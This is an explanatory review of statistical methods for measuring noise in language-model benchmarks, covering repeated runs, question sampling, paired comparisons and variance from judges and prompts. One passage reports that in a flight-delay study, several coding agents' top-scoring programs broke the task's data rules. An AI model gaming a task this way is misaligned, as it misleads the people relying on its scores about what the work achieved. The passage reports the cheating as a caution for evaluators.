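In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, GPT-5.1's 118 mixed results imply run-to-run noise of 2.7 to 3.1 points, less than the observed 4.1. With only four runs, chance alone could produce this gap, so it isn't clear evidence of extra noise.

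Shared causes can also hide noise. If a server saves an answer and returns it for later runs, the runs look more consistent than independent runs would, and both estimates are too low. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that such caching, or gradual changes at the provider, would break the independence assumption.

### More variation than coin flips predict

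Some 2026 studies report that repeated results vary more than a simple coin-flip model predicts. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026) compares two models of an agent's repeated attempts at a task. In the first, the probability of success, p, depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, so the number of successes should vary like the number of heads from a coin with that p. The second, a *beta-binomial* model, lets p vary around the predicted value. It fitted much better on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

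*HoF-Bench* (2026), a software-security benchmark, had a similar result. Its comparison of models used expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. The coin-flip version was worse by 155, with a standard error of 21.

This doesn't necessarily mean that scores vary more between runs. If p is fixed and the attempts are independent, the number of successes follows the coin-flip pattern. Extra variation can mean that p changed between runs or that the attempts weren't independent, but it can also mean that the coin-flip model predicted the wrong p. For example, an agent might be much better at one task than its overall ability suggests, and succeed at it every time. In *HoF-Bench*, letting tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak systems reduced the coin-flip model's deficit from 155 to 110, so at least part of the extra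 variation probably came from oversimplifying the tasks. The within-question method avoids this problem because it estimates each p(1 − p) directly from the repeated answers.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The largest direct study of run-to-run noise in agents is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Bjarnason and colleagues made 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models with two kinds of agent software at two temperatures each. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

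To see how many runs a comparison needs, suppose two agents each complete K runs on the same questions and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/K). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and 0.84 to raise the chance of reaching it from 50% to 80%. Each agent therefore needs about 16 × (σ/difference)² runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give these numbers for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data.

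| Real difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs. At the median standard deviation, detecting a 1-point gain takes 36,000 attempts across the two agents. The attempts in this study used about 426,000 tokens each, so that comparison would use roughly 15 billion tokens. The result would still apply only to these 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out question-sampling noise.

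Noise is a bigger problem for a team that cares about one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each program by its AUROC on a million flights withheld from the agents. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the agent with the lower long-run average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest differences between agents would take about 39 runs per agent on one model and about 113 on another.

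With only one task, there are no other questions to average over, so the spread of repeated scores is the only estimate of the noise. Fifty-two runs are enough to estimate that spread to within about 10%, but three would give a very poor estimate.

### What further repeats can buy

More runs can reduce run-to-run noise as far as the budget allows, but they don't reduce question-sampling noise, which matters if the score is meant to represent other questions of the same kind. Miller calculates the effect for a benchmark where p, the chance of a correct answer to a question, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance with K answers per question is (1 + 2/K)/3 of the variance with one answer. Two answers reduce it by a third and four by a half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

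Zhou and colleagues measured this limit for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. They define a *variance ceiling*, which is the total variance for a single run divided by the variance that would remain after unlimited runs:

1 + (average of p(1 − p)) / (variance of p).

Miller's example has a ceiling of 3. In this study, the median ceiling was 1.34, and individual models ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for further runs to average out.

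| Answers per question | Fall in variance, Miller's example | Fall in variance, ceiling of 1.34 | Fall in run-to-run variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 13% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 19% | 75% |
| 6 | 56% | 21% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 25% | 100% |

The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by a smaller percentage than the variance does. For the median model, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14%. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues expect a larger maximum reduction on benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty.

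A new question reduces both kinds of noise, so if questions cost nothing, the best use of a budget is to collect one answer to each of many questions. But questions are often expensive to write and check. On this benchmark, repeating answers becomes worthwhile once a new question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs per question is best when it costs about 88 times as much.

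Separating the two kinds of noise takes more than one run, even where repeats add little precision. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs for this before doing more. Repeats can also help find faulty questions. For this, *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) uses each question's share of right answers as a difficulty score and maps the questions by difficulty and meaning.

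Evaluators shouldn't pool all the answers as if each came from a new question. With 99 problems and five runs, this would treat 495 related results as independent. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99.

### Lowering the temperature

Setting the temperature to zero can reduce the number of repeated runs needed, but it can also change the score. Blackwell and colleagues recommend it, along with a fixed seed, unless the evaluation is about creativity or a model's default settings. Most of the models they tested in 2024 varied less this way and rarely needed more than three repeats to get a prediction interval less than one point wide. However, the change also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one benchmark from 55% to 59%.

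Miller argues against lowering the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it can shift the score, and it turns run-to-run noise into question-sampling noise, which repeated runs can't average out. Suppose a model's probability p of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, so its long-run score is 67%. At temperature zero, p becomes 1 for three quarters of the questions and 0 for the rest. The score rises to 75%, and the variance of p across questions grows from 1/27 to 3/16, about five times as much.

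The two recommendations partly serve different purposes. Blackwell and colleagues want repeated runs of the same benchmark to give the same score, while Miller is also concerned with how well the score represents new questions. If users will run the model at its normal temperature, testing it at temperature zero gives a steadier score for a setting they won't use.

For agents, temperature zero may not make the score steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six combinations of model and agent software, and the standard deviation did not fall in any of them. Lowering the temperature only delayed the first difference between attempts. For one agent, the median position of that difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One attempt then continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code, and the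 other with a plan to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

### Pass@k and pass^k

An average score doesn't show whether an agent always solves the same tasks or sometimes solves many different ones. Two measures of this consistency are *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, they are the averages of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. With k = 1, both equal the average score.

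In practice p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into these formulas gives biased results. Bjarnason and colleagues instead calculate the share of possible groups of k attempts in which all, or at least one, succeed. If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeed in three pairs and at least one succeeds in nine, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. The simple formulas would give 36% and 84%.

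| Model or agent | One attempt | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip model (p = 0.5 on every question) | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| All-or-nothing model (p = 1 or 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The last two rows show agents from the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. DeepSWE-preview solves more than half of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but it solves fewer than one in six on all five. The largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points between one attempt and five, came from an agent running at temperature zero.

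The ordinary score minus pass^2 is the average of p minus the average of p², which is the average of p(1 − p). This difference equals the within-question estimate with its K/(K − 1) correction when pass^2 is calculated by counting pairs. Readers can therefore calculate the run-to-run standard error if evaluators publish the score, pass^2 and the number of questions, provided the answers are independent.

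The published figures for k = 5 allow a rougher check. Fitting a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to DeepSWE-preview's results in the table gives run-to-run noise of 1.3 to 1.4 points. This is close to the ten run scores' standard deviation of 1.5 points, so there is no sign that shared events added much noise.

The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. Pass^k suits a support agent that has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. Pass@k suits tasks where a reliable check, such as a computer-checked proof, can pick out a successful attempt. Without such a check, a user may have a right answer among five attempts and not know which one it is.

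Choosing the attempt with the highest score can also reward cheating. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that ten of the 312 programs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules. Rejecting such programs first and then keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUROC by 0.0081. Three runs were therefore enough to get a better program, even though they were too few to rank the agents reliably.

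## Measuring noise from the choice of questions

Running a benchmark again shows how much its score changes when the model answers the same questions differently. An evaluator could measure how much the score would change with different questions by writing several equally good benchmarks and comparing the results. Usually only one exists, so the evaluator has to estimate this noise from how much scores vary across its questions.

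### The standard error and the bootstrap

The usual method treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger supply, which Miller calls a super-population. If that is true, the grades in the benchmark are about as spread out as grades across the whole supply would be. The average of n independent grades then has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single grade:

**standard error = standard deviation of the grades / √n.**

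For right-or-wrong grades, this is the formula √(s(1 − s)/n) from earlier sections. The general version also works for partial credit, where the right-or-wrong formula can give a standard error that is far too large. If every answer gets half marks, the grades do not vary, but that formula gives the same standard error as for a model that gets half the questions right. Miller found the formula mistakenly applied to partial credit in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

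In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, the grades had a standard deviation of 0.89, so the standard error is 0.89/√37, or 0.15. The paper then adds run-to-run noise, which raises the standard error to 0.17. If the 0.89 comes from a single run, this step counts run-to-run noise twice, because the spread of single grades already includes it.

The *bootstrap* estimates the same quantity by simulation:

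1. Draw n questions at random from the benchmark's n questions, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score on this new set.
3. Repeat these steps thousands of times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the simulated scores as the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% as the confidence interval.

For an ordinary average, the simulation only reproduces the formula's result, so Miller considers it unnecessary. It is more useful for results that have no simple formula. *Watson & Holmes*, for example, placed GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile of human scores. Resampling the questions gave an interval from the 34th to the 71st percentile. Resampling the runs and the five human participants as well widened the interval to between the 0th and 91st percentiles.

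More answers to the same questions cannot remove question-sampling noise, as Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, shows with simulated benchmarks of 1,000 questions. Ye estimated roughly what share of the questions a model could ever solve. Raising the number of attempts per question from 32 to 512 narrowed the interval for those 1,000 questions from 14.9 to 3.2 percentage points. For new questions of the same kind, the narrowest interval in the comparison shrank only from 12.3 to 5.6 points. That is about the width that someone who knew every p exactly would still need. (The interval for the fixed questions starts out wider because Ye's method gives a stricter guarantee.)

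### Are the questions a random sample?

Few benchmarks choose all their questions by random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions and 7.0% used it for all of them, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

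A standard error does not measure a bias that all the questions share. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with larger numbers. Zhou and colleagues used 99 programming problems, which were almost all of the 100 most recent free problems on one website rather than a random draw. The researchers call it an idealisation to treat them as a sample.

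The idealisation is still useful if new questions made in the same way would give similar scores. Researchers have sometimes tested this. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) used a new set of Wikipedia questions for SQuAD, a reading test, and the models' scores closely matched their original ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used new questions for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, but the leading models showed little or no drop.

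Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, automated the process. A language model turned each benchmark problem into a template, with one program to fill in new values and another to calculate the answer. Sixteen models averaged 84.46% on the 30 original AIME 2024 problems and 70.25% on new versions of them, and every model scored lower on the new versions. Scores hardly changed on GSM8K, which is well known but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely used. On AIME 2025, which had been public for less time, scores dropped about half as much as on AIME 2024. This pattern suggests that the models were familiar with the AIME 2024 problems, and makes it unlikely that the rewriting caused the drop.

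All 16 models answered the same new versions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If those versions happened to be hard, every model would do worse. Cheng and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from the variation between models, so the intervals do not measure how the drop would change with a different 30 competition problems. The unchanged scores on the other benchmarks are better evidence for familiarity.

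For AIME 2024, the usual standard error of a single run at 84% is 6.6 points. This accounts for the chance that the 30 problems drawn were unusually easy or hard, but not for models having seen them before. Adding more problems from an equally familiar source would shrink the standard error but not the 14-point gap.

### Questions that share a passage

The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. In the extreme case, the model answers either all or none of the questions about each passage correctly. A test with 100 passages and ten questions on each would then provide only as much information as 100 independent questions, and the formula would give a standard error that is too small by a factor of √10.

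*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two grades' distances from the overall score, s. With g for a grade, the formula is

**(clustered standard error)² = (usual standard error)² + [sum of (gᵢ − s)(gⱼ − s)] / n²,**

where the sum covers all pairs of different questions i and j within a group, counting each pair in both orders. If questions in a group tend to be right together or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

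Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
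|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

On DROP, a difference that seemed to be three standard errors would really be only one. RACE-H needs little correction, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. Group size is not the only reason the benchmarks differ. If all groups within each benchmark were the same size, the ratios would imply a correlation between two grades in the same group of about 0.5 on DROP, 0.3 on MGSM and 0.1 on RACE-H.

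An evaluator bootstraps grouped questions by resampling whole groups. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of sign-language translation, tests each translated passage with five or six questions on average. It resamples the passages and keeps each one's questions together, because resampling the questions separately would make the interval too narrow. Its intervals don't account for the variation that would come from writing new questions about the same passages.

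### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), which says that the average of many independent grades approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation can be poor when there are few questions, and small benchmarks are common because expert questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists examples such as a set of 75 machine-learning competitions and a benchmark that averages 55 questions per task.

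In simulations of thousands of small evaluations where the model's true accuracy was known, nominal 95% intervals based on 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. The bootstrap also did badly. The problem is most obvious when a model answers every question correctly, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Resampling does not help, since every bootstrap sample is perfect too.

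The *Wilson interval* avoids this. The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method instead asks which true accuracies are compatible with the score, using the standard error that each of those accuracies would produce. With z = 1.96, the interval is

[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Another option is a *Bayesian* interval, which starts with a *prior*, a description of how plausible each accuracy is before the test. If all accuracies are equally plausible before the test and the model gets R of n questions right, their plausibility after the test is given by a beta distribution with parameters R + 1 and n − R + 1. The interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Standard software calculates both intervals in a line or two of code.

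| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 right | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 18 of 20 right | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 right | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 83% to 94% |

Both alternatives had close to the right coverage in the simulations. For the Bayesian interval, this is partly by design, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the distribution they used as its prior. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual interval's. The Wilson interval's good coverage is more reassuring because that interval needs no prior.

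Neither interval in the table corrects for questions that share a passage. Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in the simulations with small numbers of grouped questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. That model again matched the process that generated the simulated data, and it may not match real benchmarks as well.

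Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 questions. The paper's accompanying software chooses an interval to suit the sample size and type of grade, and reports no statistics below 15 questions. Arawjo also found that one Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same right-or-wrong questions became less accurate beyond about 125 questions. No single method is reliable at every sample size, but the Wilson interval is a good default for one model's right-or-wrong score on independent questions.

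### Modelling question difficulty

A statistical model that includes the difficulty of each question can give narrower intervals. Keller and colleagues use *generalized linear mixed models* for this. A simple model of this kind is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question.

If the ability is 1, then p is 73% for a question of difficulty 0 and 27% for one of difficulty 2. The statistical model also assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve across the supply of questions. The evaluator estimates the abilities and the shape of the curve, then averages p over the curve to estimate accuracy on new questions.

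On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave the narrowest intervals for accuracy on new questions, the usual formula gave the widest, and averaging several answers per question came in between. The three accuracy estimates were similar. According to NIST, which published the work, the extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, and the intervals can be wrong if those assumptions are false. The method offers ways to check some of these assumptions.

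It also shows which questions are hard. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models tested, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to difficulty for the models. NIST suggests using such estimates to find faulty questions. Wang is more sceptical, because when run-to-run noise is large, a few answers can't reliably show that a question is faulty.

The simple model above also assumes that a stronger language model has a higher p on every question, which is not always true in real data. Wang's companion website reports that on 24% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, success was negatively correlated with overall model quality. Some of those correlations are probably due to chance, but an evaluator should look for such questions before trusting the narrower interval.

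### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, much of the question-sampling noise cancels out. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores and may hardly affect the difference between them. To account for this, the evaluator subtracts one model's grade from the other's on each question and applies the standard error formula to the n differences.

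For right-or-wrong grades with one answer per question, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. Let a be the share of questions that only model A got right and b the share that only model B got right. The difference between the scores is a − b. The square of each difference is 1 whenever the models disagree, so the average square is a + b and

**(standard error of the difference)² = [a + b − (a − b)²] / n.**

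Questions that both models got right or both got wrong add nothing to a or b, so you can't tell from two scores alone how noisy their difference is. In an invented example, model A scores 60% and model B scores 57% on 500 questions.

| Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right | Standard error of the difference | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 114 | 3.1 points | 1.0 |
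| 40 | 25 | 1.6 points | 1.9 |
| 30 | 15 | 1.3 points | 2.2 |

In the top row, the models agree only as often as they would if their results were unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. In the bottom row, the same 3-point lead has a z-score above the usual threshold of 1.96.

The law of total variance shows which part of the noise pairing removes. Write p_A and p_B for the two models' success probabilities on a question. The variance of the difference between two grades is

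**variance of (p_A − p_B) + average of p_A(1 − p_A) + average of p_B(1 − p_B).**

The first term is the question-sampling noise, which is zero if p_A and p_B are equal on every question and small if they are strongly correlated. The other terms are the two models' run-to-run noise, which doesn't cancel because the models' random choices are independent. Pairing therefore removes only question-sampling noise, and averaging repeated answers removes only run-to-run noise.

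The invented 200-question benchmark from earlier shows the effect of using both. A second model led by 3 points over five runs, and the standard error of that lead could be as large as 4.4 points for new questions. The standard error falls to 1.7 points if the models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, and to 1.4 points if the correlation is 0.95. In the second case, the lead is 2.2 standard errors.

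If the models disagree on only a few questions, an exact test is safer than the standard error or the bootstrap. *McNemar's test* ignores the questions on which the models agree and treats the rest as fair coin flips. Suppose two models differ on five of 200 questions and the same model is right each time. Five fair coins would all land on the same side with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, so this could be chance. The bootstrap would put that probability at about 1%, because a resampled set shows no lead only if it contains none of those five questions. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tests how the wording of requests affects email agents, uses McNemar's test because fewer than ten results differed in 20 of its 114 comparisons on one data set.

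Miller also turns the variance formula into a rule for planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the 5% significance level, with K answers per question from each model, an evaluation needs about

**n = 7.85 × [variance of (p_A − p_B) + (run-to-run terms)/K] / d²**

independent questions. In Miller's example, the variance of (p_A − p_B) is 1/9. Even without run-to-run noise, detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions. (Miller derives the 1/9 from two models whose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but those conditions give 1/12, and about 727 questions.) If the variance is 1/9 and each model's run-to-run term is 1/6, the smallest difference that a test with 198 questions and one answer each can reliably detect is about 13 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to about 7.5.

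### Measurements from 100,000 pairs of models

How much pairing helps in practice depends on how similar real models are. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the total noise in a paired comparison is easy to predict. For models with similar scores, the standard error of the difference is about the same as the usual standard error of one model's score:

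**standard error of (A − B) ≈ √(s(1 − s)/n).**

Without pairing, it would be √2 times as large. The rule is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' grades.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which both language models have the same p on each question. Across questions, p follows a beta distribution with parameters s and 1 − s, so p is near 0 or 1 on most questions. The average of p(1 − p) is then s(1 − s)/2. Because the two models have the same p, the difference between their grades has no question-sampling noise. The variance of its run-to-run noise is twice the average of p(1 − p), or s(1 − s), which is also the total variance of one model's grade.

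With this rule, a reader can judge published scores without seeing the individual grades. On a 500-question benchmark with scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a lead of less than 4.4 points could easily be chance. The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests where models score little better than random guessing, because their results are closer to independent. When two systems share some of their answers, such as when one only adds a fixed filter to the other, there is less noise than the rule predicts.

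Wang also found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than question-sampling noise once the models are paired. The evidence is particularly good for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, because Wang had about 1,000 answers to each problem from each model. The question-sampling standard error on MATH500 was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error. Wang's companion website gives typical standard errors for two software benchmarks, in percentage points.

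| | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, total | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| One model, question-sampling only | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Paired difference, total | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Paired difference, question-sampling only | 0.22 | 0.25 |

For a single model on SWE-bench Verified, most of the noise comes from the choice of tasks. Pairing, which compares two models on the same tasks, removes nearly all of that noise. The rest is almost entirely run-to-run noise, which averaging over repeated runs can reduce. The smallest significant difference is 6.1 points for unpaired scores and 3.7 points for paired ones. If each model attempted every task ten times, the paired figure would fall to about 1.2 points. The estimates of noise from the choice of tasks are less certain than those of total noise, because the public leaderboard has only one answer per task from each system,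 which is not enough to separate the two kinds of noise.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that most of the noise in a single model's score came from the choice of questions and that repeated runs helped little. Pairing does not affect the noise in a single model's score. Even with paired comparisons, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard. They tested on few problems and used a low temperature, which leaves less run-to-run noise to average out.

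HumanEval, an older benchmark of 164 programming problems, shows how much an evaluator can gain from using both methods. Wang gives these figures for two typical models that score about 50%.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
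| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Reducing 11 points to 3 only by adding problems would take about 13 times as many problems, or more than 2,000. Pairing needs no extra data if the evaluator has kept the grade of every answer, so anyone can make the comparison if a leaderboard publishes those grades.

A small difference between two models may not matter to users, even if it is statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models with success probabilities of 60% and 61% on every true-or-false question in a test. With enough answers, the 1-point difference becomes significant. But a user who asked either model each question many times and took the more common answer would get nearly every question right.

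Wang's measurements cover only tests that grade answers for correctness, so the rule may not hold for ratings of style or helpfulness. Wang also treats all questions as independent. Many SWE-bench tasks come from the same software projects, and Wang notes that correcting for such clusters could widen the intervals further. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors also works on paired differences, with the tasks from each project forming one cluster.

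Run-to-run noise tended to be larger than noise from the choice of questions at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, but it can be smaller at low temperatures, as it was on CRUXEval. An evaluator who tests models at a low temperature should therefore measure both kinds of noise in a small pilot before collecting repeated answers, because adding questions may reduce the total noise more for the same budget.

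## Measuring the effect of prompts, graders and test set-ups

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces question-sampling noise and run-to-run noise, but not the effect of choices the evaluator makes once for the whole evaluation, such as the prompt wording, the grading model and the test machine's memory. A lenient grader, for example, is lenient on every question, so adding questions leaves the score just as inflated.

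### Why intervals can get worse as benchmarks grow

Let v be the variance of a single grade, and u the variance between the long-run scores that different reasonable set-ups would give. For n questions and one set-up:

**variance of the score = v/n + u**

**variance that the usual interval allows for = v/n**

As n grows, the interval narrows towards a single point, but the score stays about √u away from the average over set-ups. In this invented example, the model scores about 50%, so v is 0.25, and the standard deviation between set-ups, √u, is 2 points.

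| Questions | Usual standard error | Actual standard error | How often a "95%" interval contains the average over set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.4 points | 93% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points | 86% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 37% |

The usual interval is still correct for new questions with the same prompt, grader and machine, but it is wrong if readers take the score to describe the model under any reasonable set-up.

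*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three language-model judges, each with five prompts, graded 4,676 pairs of answers. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt as the truth and drew samples graded by only one combination. The usual 95% interval contained that average about 95% of the time with 100 pairs, but only 79% of the time with 2,000. By the formula above, a spread of roughly 1.3 points between combinations is enough to cause that drop. Intervals that accounted for variation between judges and prompts contained the average at least 95% of the time.

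### Crossing the choices

Messing's method adapts *generalizability theory*, which comes from psychological and educational testing. It has three steps:

1. Grade every item with every combination of prompt, judge and temperature, and repeat each combination several times.
2. Estimate how much variance each choice contributes, alone and in pairs.
3. Use these estimates to project the standard error of other designs, such as one with more judges and fewer items.

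The pairs in step 2 are called *interactions*. If one judge labels 96% of responses safe and another labels 92% safe, the judges differ consistently. If both label 94% safe but label different responses unsafe, their disagreement is an interaction between response and judge.

For step 3, suppose a design has N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats. Leaving out temperature and some leftover variation, the variance of the average grade is

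**item/N + prompt/V + judge/M + (item × prompt)/(NV) + (item × judge)/(NM) + (prompt × judge)/(VM) + repeats/(NVMR),**

where each name stands for the variance that source contributes. Adding items shrinks only the terms with N in the denominator. For a claim about these exact items only, the item/N term drops out.

### Judges in a safety test

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Four models each answered 36 requests, and Messing dropped three of the responses, leaving 141. Three judge models graded each response eight times with every combination of five prompts and three temperatures, producing 50,760 grades. About 94% of the grades were "safe".

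The second column of this table gives shares of the variance of a single grade, and the last column gives shares of the variance of the average. The paper does not report the two small judge figures in the second column, but they can be calculated from the other figures using the formula.

| Source of variance | Share for one grade | Divided by | Share for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent differences between judges | about 1% | 3 | 43.8% |
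| Differences between responses | 18% | 141 | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 44% | 423 | 16.7% |
| Prompts affecting judges differently | about 1% | 15 | 12.4% |
| Leftover variation and repeats | 28% | 6,345 or more | under 1% |

Disagreement between judges about particular responses is the largest source of variance in a single grade, but it mostly averages out over 141 responses and three judges. Consistent differences between judges add very little variance to a single grade, but they are averaged over only three judges, so they become the largest source of error in the overall safety rate. The general effect of prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

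Doubling the number of responses would lower the standard error by about 10%, and doubling the number of judges would lower it by about 20%. Messing projects that three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% compared with a baseline of one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. The full experiment, with five prompts and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost.

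The 43.8% share depends on what the three judges represent. Messing measures their spread around their own average and does not present it as the spread of all possible judges. If they were a sample from a wider pool, the usual small-sample correction would raise the share to about 54%. That would still be a rough guess, because with three judges the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. For a claim about the average verdict of these three judges only, the judge term would drop out.

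The responses are also less independent than the formula assumes, because up to four of them answer the same request. If all the models tend to give borderline responses to the same requests, the choice of requests adds more variance than the table suggests.

### Questions and prompts on MMLU

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so it needs no judge. Messing gave 200 of its questions to three models with the same range of prompts, temperatures and repeats. For a single set-up, the usual standard error was on average 57% smaller than one that also allowed for variation across these choices. A reported margin of 3 points should therefore have been about 7. The usual standard error was 43% too small in the safety study and 41% too small in a study that rated the political leaning of texts.

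The usual 95% intervals on MMLU contained each model's average over all set-ups 93% of the time, although an error of 57% would normally reduce that to about 60%. According to Messing, this is because prompt wording had little effect on two of the three models. Another likely reason is that every set-up used the same 200 questions. The intervals allowed for noise from sampling questions, but the check did not include that noise, so the 93% figure is weak evidence of how well the intervals would do on new questions.

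Differences between questions in the same subject area accounted for 43.4% of the variance of a single grade, and another 20.6% arose because some questions were harder for some models than for others. The overall effect of prompt wording accounted for only 0.5%, but wordings that helped on some questions and hurt on others accounted for a further 7.6%.

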